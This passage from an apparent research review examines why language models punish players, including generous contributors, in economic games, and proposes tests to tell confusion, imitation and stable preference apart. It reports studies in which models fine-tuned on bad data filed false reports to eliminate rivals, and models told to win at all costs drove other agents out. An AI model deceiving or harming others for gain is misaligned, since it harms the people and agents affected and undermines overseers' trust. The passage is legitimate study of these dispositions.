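In several studies, a model judges one act by a stranger. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a game in which one player divides $30 with another, and the model can spend part of its own $10 to wipe out the divider's earnings. It found that several models, including GPT-4o, punished unfair divisions about as often as humans do.

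*Outraged AI* (2025) found that all four models it tested punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The models mostly distinguished equal splits from unequal ones. Their punishment rose sharply when the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about as high up to 20:10, whereas people punished more as the split became more unfair. The cost of punishing also affected the models' decisions less than it affected people's.

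Such a punisher may deter poorly even when $p$, the rate at which it punishes rule-breakers, is much higher than $q$, the rate at which it punishes rule-keepers. A divider who expects the same punishment for keeping 16 as for keeping 20 has no reason to stop at 16.

These designs leave out the people an antisocial punisher would target. The splits in *Outraged AI* ranged from equal to selfish, so nobody gave away more than half. The punishment prompts in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* presented a partner who had given nothing, including in a version where the model was only a bystander. A model that would punish anyone, whatever they had given, looks like a strict enforcer in such a test.

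### Why a model might punish a contributor

Before attributing the punishment of contributors to a flaw or a taste for harm, researchers have to rule out that it benefits the punisher. In the reporting experiments by Ye and Steinhardt, the models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code made false reports mainly where removing any rival helped them, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a competitor. This looks like instrumental harm. By contrast, models that had only been told to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishing simulation that most agents were gone within three rounds, which suggests that they were following the instruction regardless of whether it benefited them.

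Teo's game offers no such gain, since a player who fines a contributor loses a token and receives nothing. Three explanations remain.

The model may be mistaking punishment points for marks out of ten. Teo's punishment prompt lists what each member put in the pot and states what a point costs and removes, but it does not repeat how the pot works. It then asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each member. A model that read this as a request for marks would give the most points to the most generous member, as the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models did. This explanation also fits the way the slopes shift with the name of the sanction.

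A model that shows this kind of confusion may still be able to recognise a defector. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents chose between cheap and expensive meals, and some had instructions to punish agents that chose the expensive meal or agents that failed to punish. They reliably identified the right targets. But they had been told whom to punish, so the result does not show that they would have worked it out from the payoffs.

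A second possibility is that the model imitates human writing. Its training text probably includes descriptions of public goods experiments, and certainly includes people expressing resentment of do-gooders. However, the models do not copy human behaviour closely. Retaliation explains part of antisocial punishment in people, but Teo's models showed little sign of it. The models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study preferred rewards where people preferred fines. Giving a model information about human behaviour also does not ensure that it acts the same way. When Zheng and colleagues gave one model historical material about the classic studies, its agents reproduced the human findings no better across the 30 tasks. A model could still be imitating what people write about punishment, such as the claim that any unfairness deserves it, rather than what people do in experiments.

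The third explanation is a stable preference for harming contributors. If a model has one, it should keep choosing to harm them when the wording, the story and the question change. The shifting slopes are evidence against this for the Qwen 2.5 models, but much weaker evidence against it for stronger models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry them out. They found stable dispositions that became stronger and more coherent as models became more capable. They studied choices between tasks, such as short or tedious ones, but the same method could be used to test whether models choose to harm a contributor, a free rider or nobody.

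A repeated harmful choice does not establish a preference for harm. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that models more often chose buttons that harmed someone after researchers altered their internal activity to induce a state associated with pain. But the models named the harmful button whichever question they were asked, so the researchers did not interpret the choice as a preference for harm. The same check would suit the public goods game. A model that names the top contributor both when asked whom to fine and when asked whom to spare is probably picking the member who stands out.

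The table sets out what each explanation predicts for a model that fines contributors, and the closest test that researchers have run.

| Change | Confusion | Imitation | Stable preference | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rules and check that the model can calculate payoffs | Stops | Continues | Continues | Agents told whom to punish, in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* |
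| Make each point add 3 tokens instead of removing them | Contributors still get the most points | Contributors get the most, as people would reward them | Contributors get few or none | Four names for one sanction, by Teo |
| Retell the game as an unfamiliar story | Unpredictable | Weakens | Continues | A narrative prompt, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |
| Give the model a different identity | Little change | Changes to match the identity | Little change | Varied personality profiles, by Zheng and colleagues |
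| Ask whom to spare | May name the same member | Names someone else | Names someone else | Reversed questions, in *The Pain Axis* |

None of these tests settles the matter. Only Teo's test took models already known to fine contributors and measured how a change affected those fines. It changed the sanction's name but not its effect, so it could not show whether the models understood that points do harm. The narrative prompt left the main patterns of cooperation in two models largely intact, but that result concerns contributions, not fines. The varied profiles made no significant difference across the 30 tasks, but they described personality, age and education, not where a person was from, such as Boston or Muscat.

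Reinforcement learning could also give a model a punishing habit that it did not learn from text. The closest evidence comes from Tran and Yu's pricing models, which learned to punish price cuts only if they had trained against a seller that cheated. Nobody appears to have trained a language model this way in a public goods game and then counted how often it fined contributors. Running the tests in the table before and after such training would show whether the training changed the model's understanding of the game or its choice of whom to harm.
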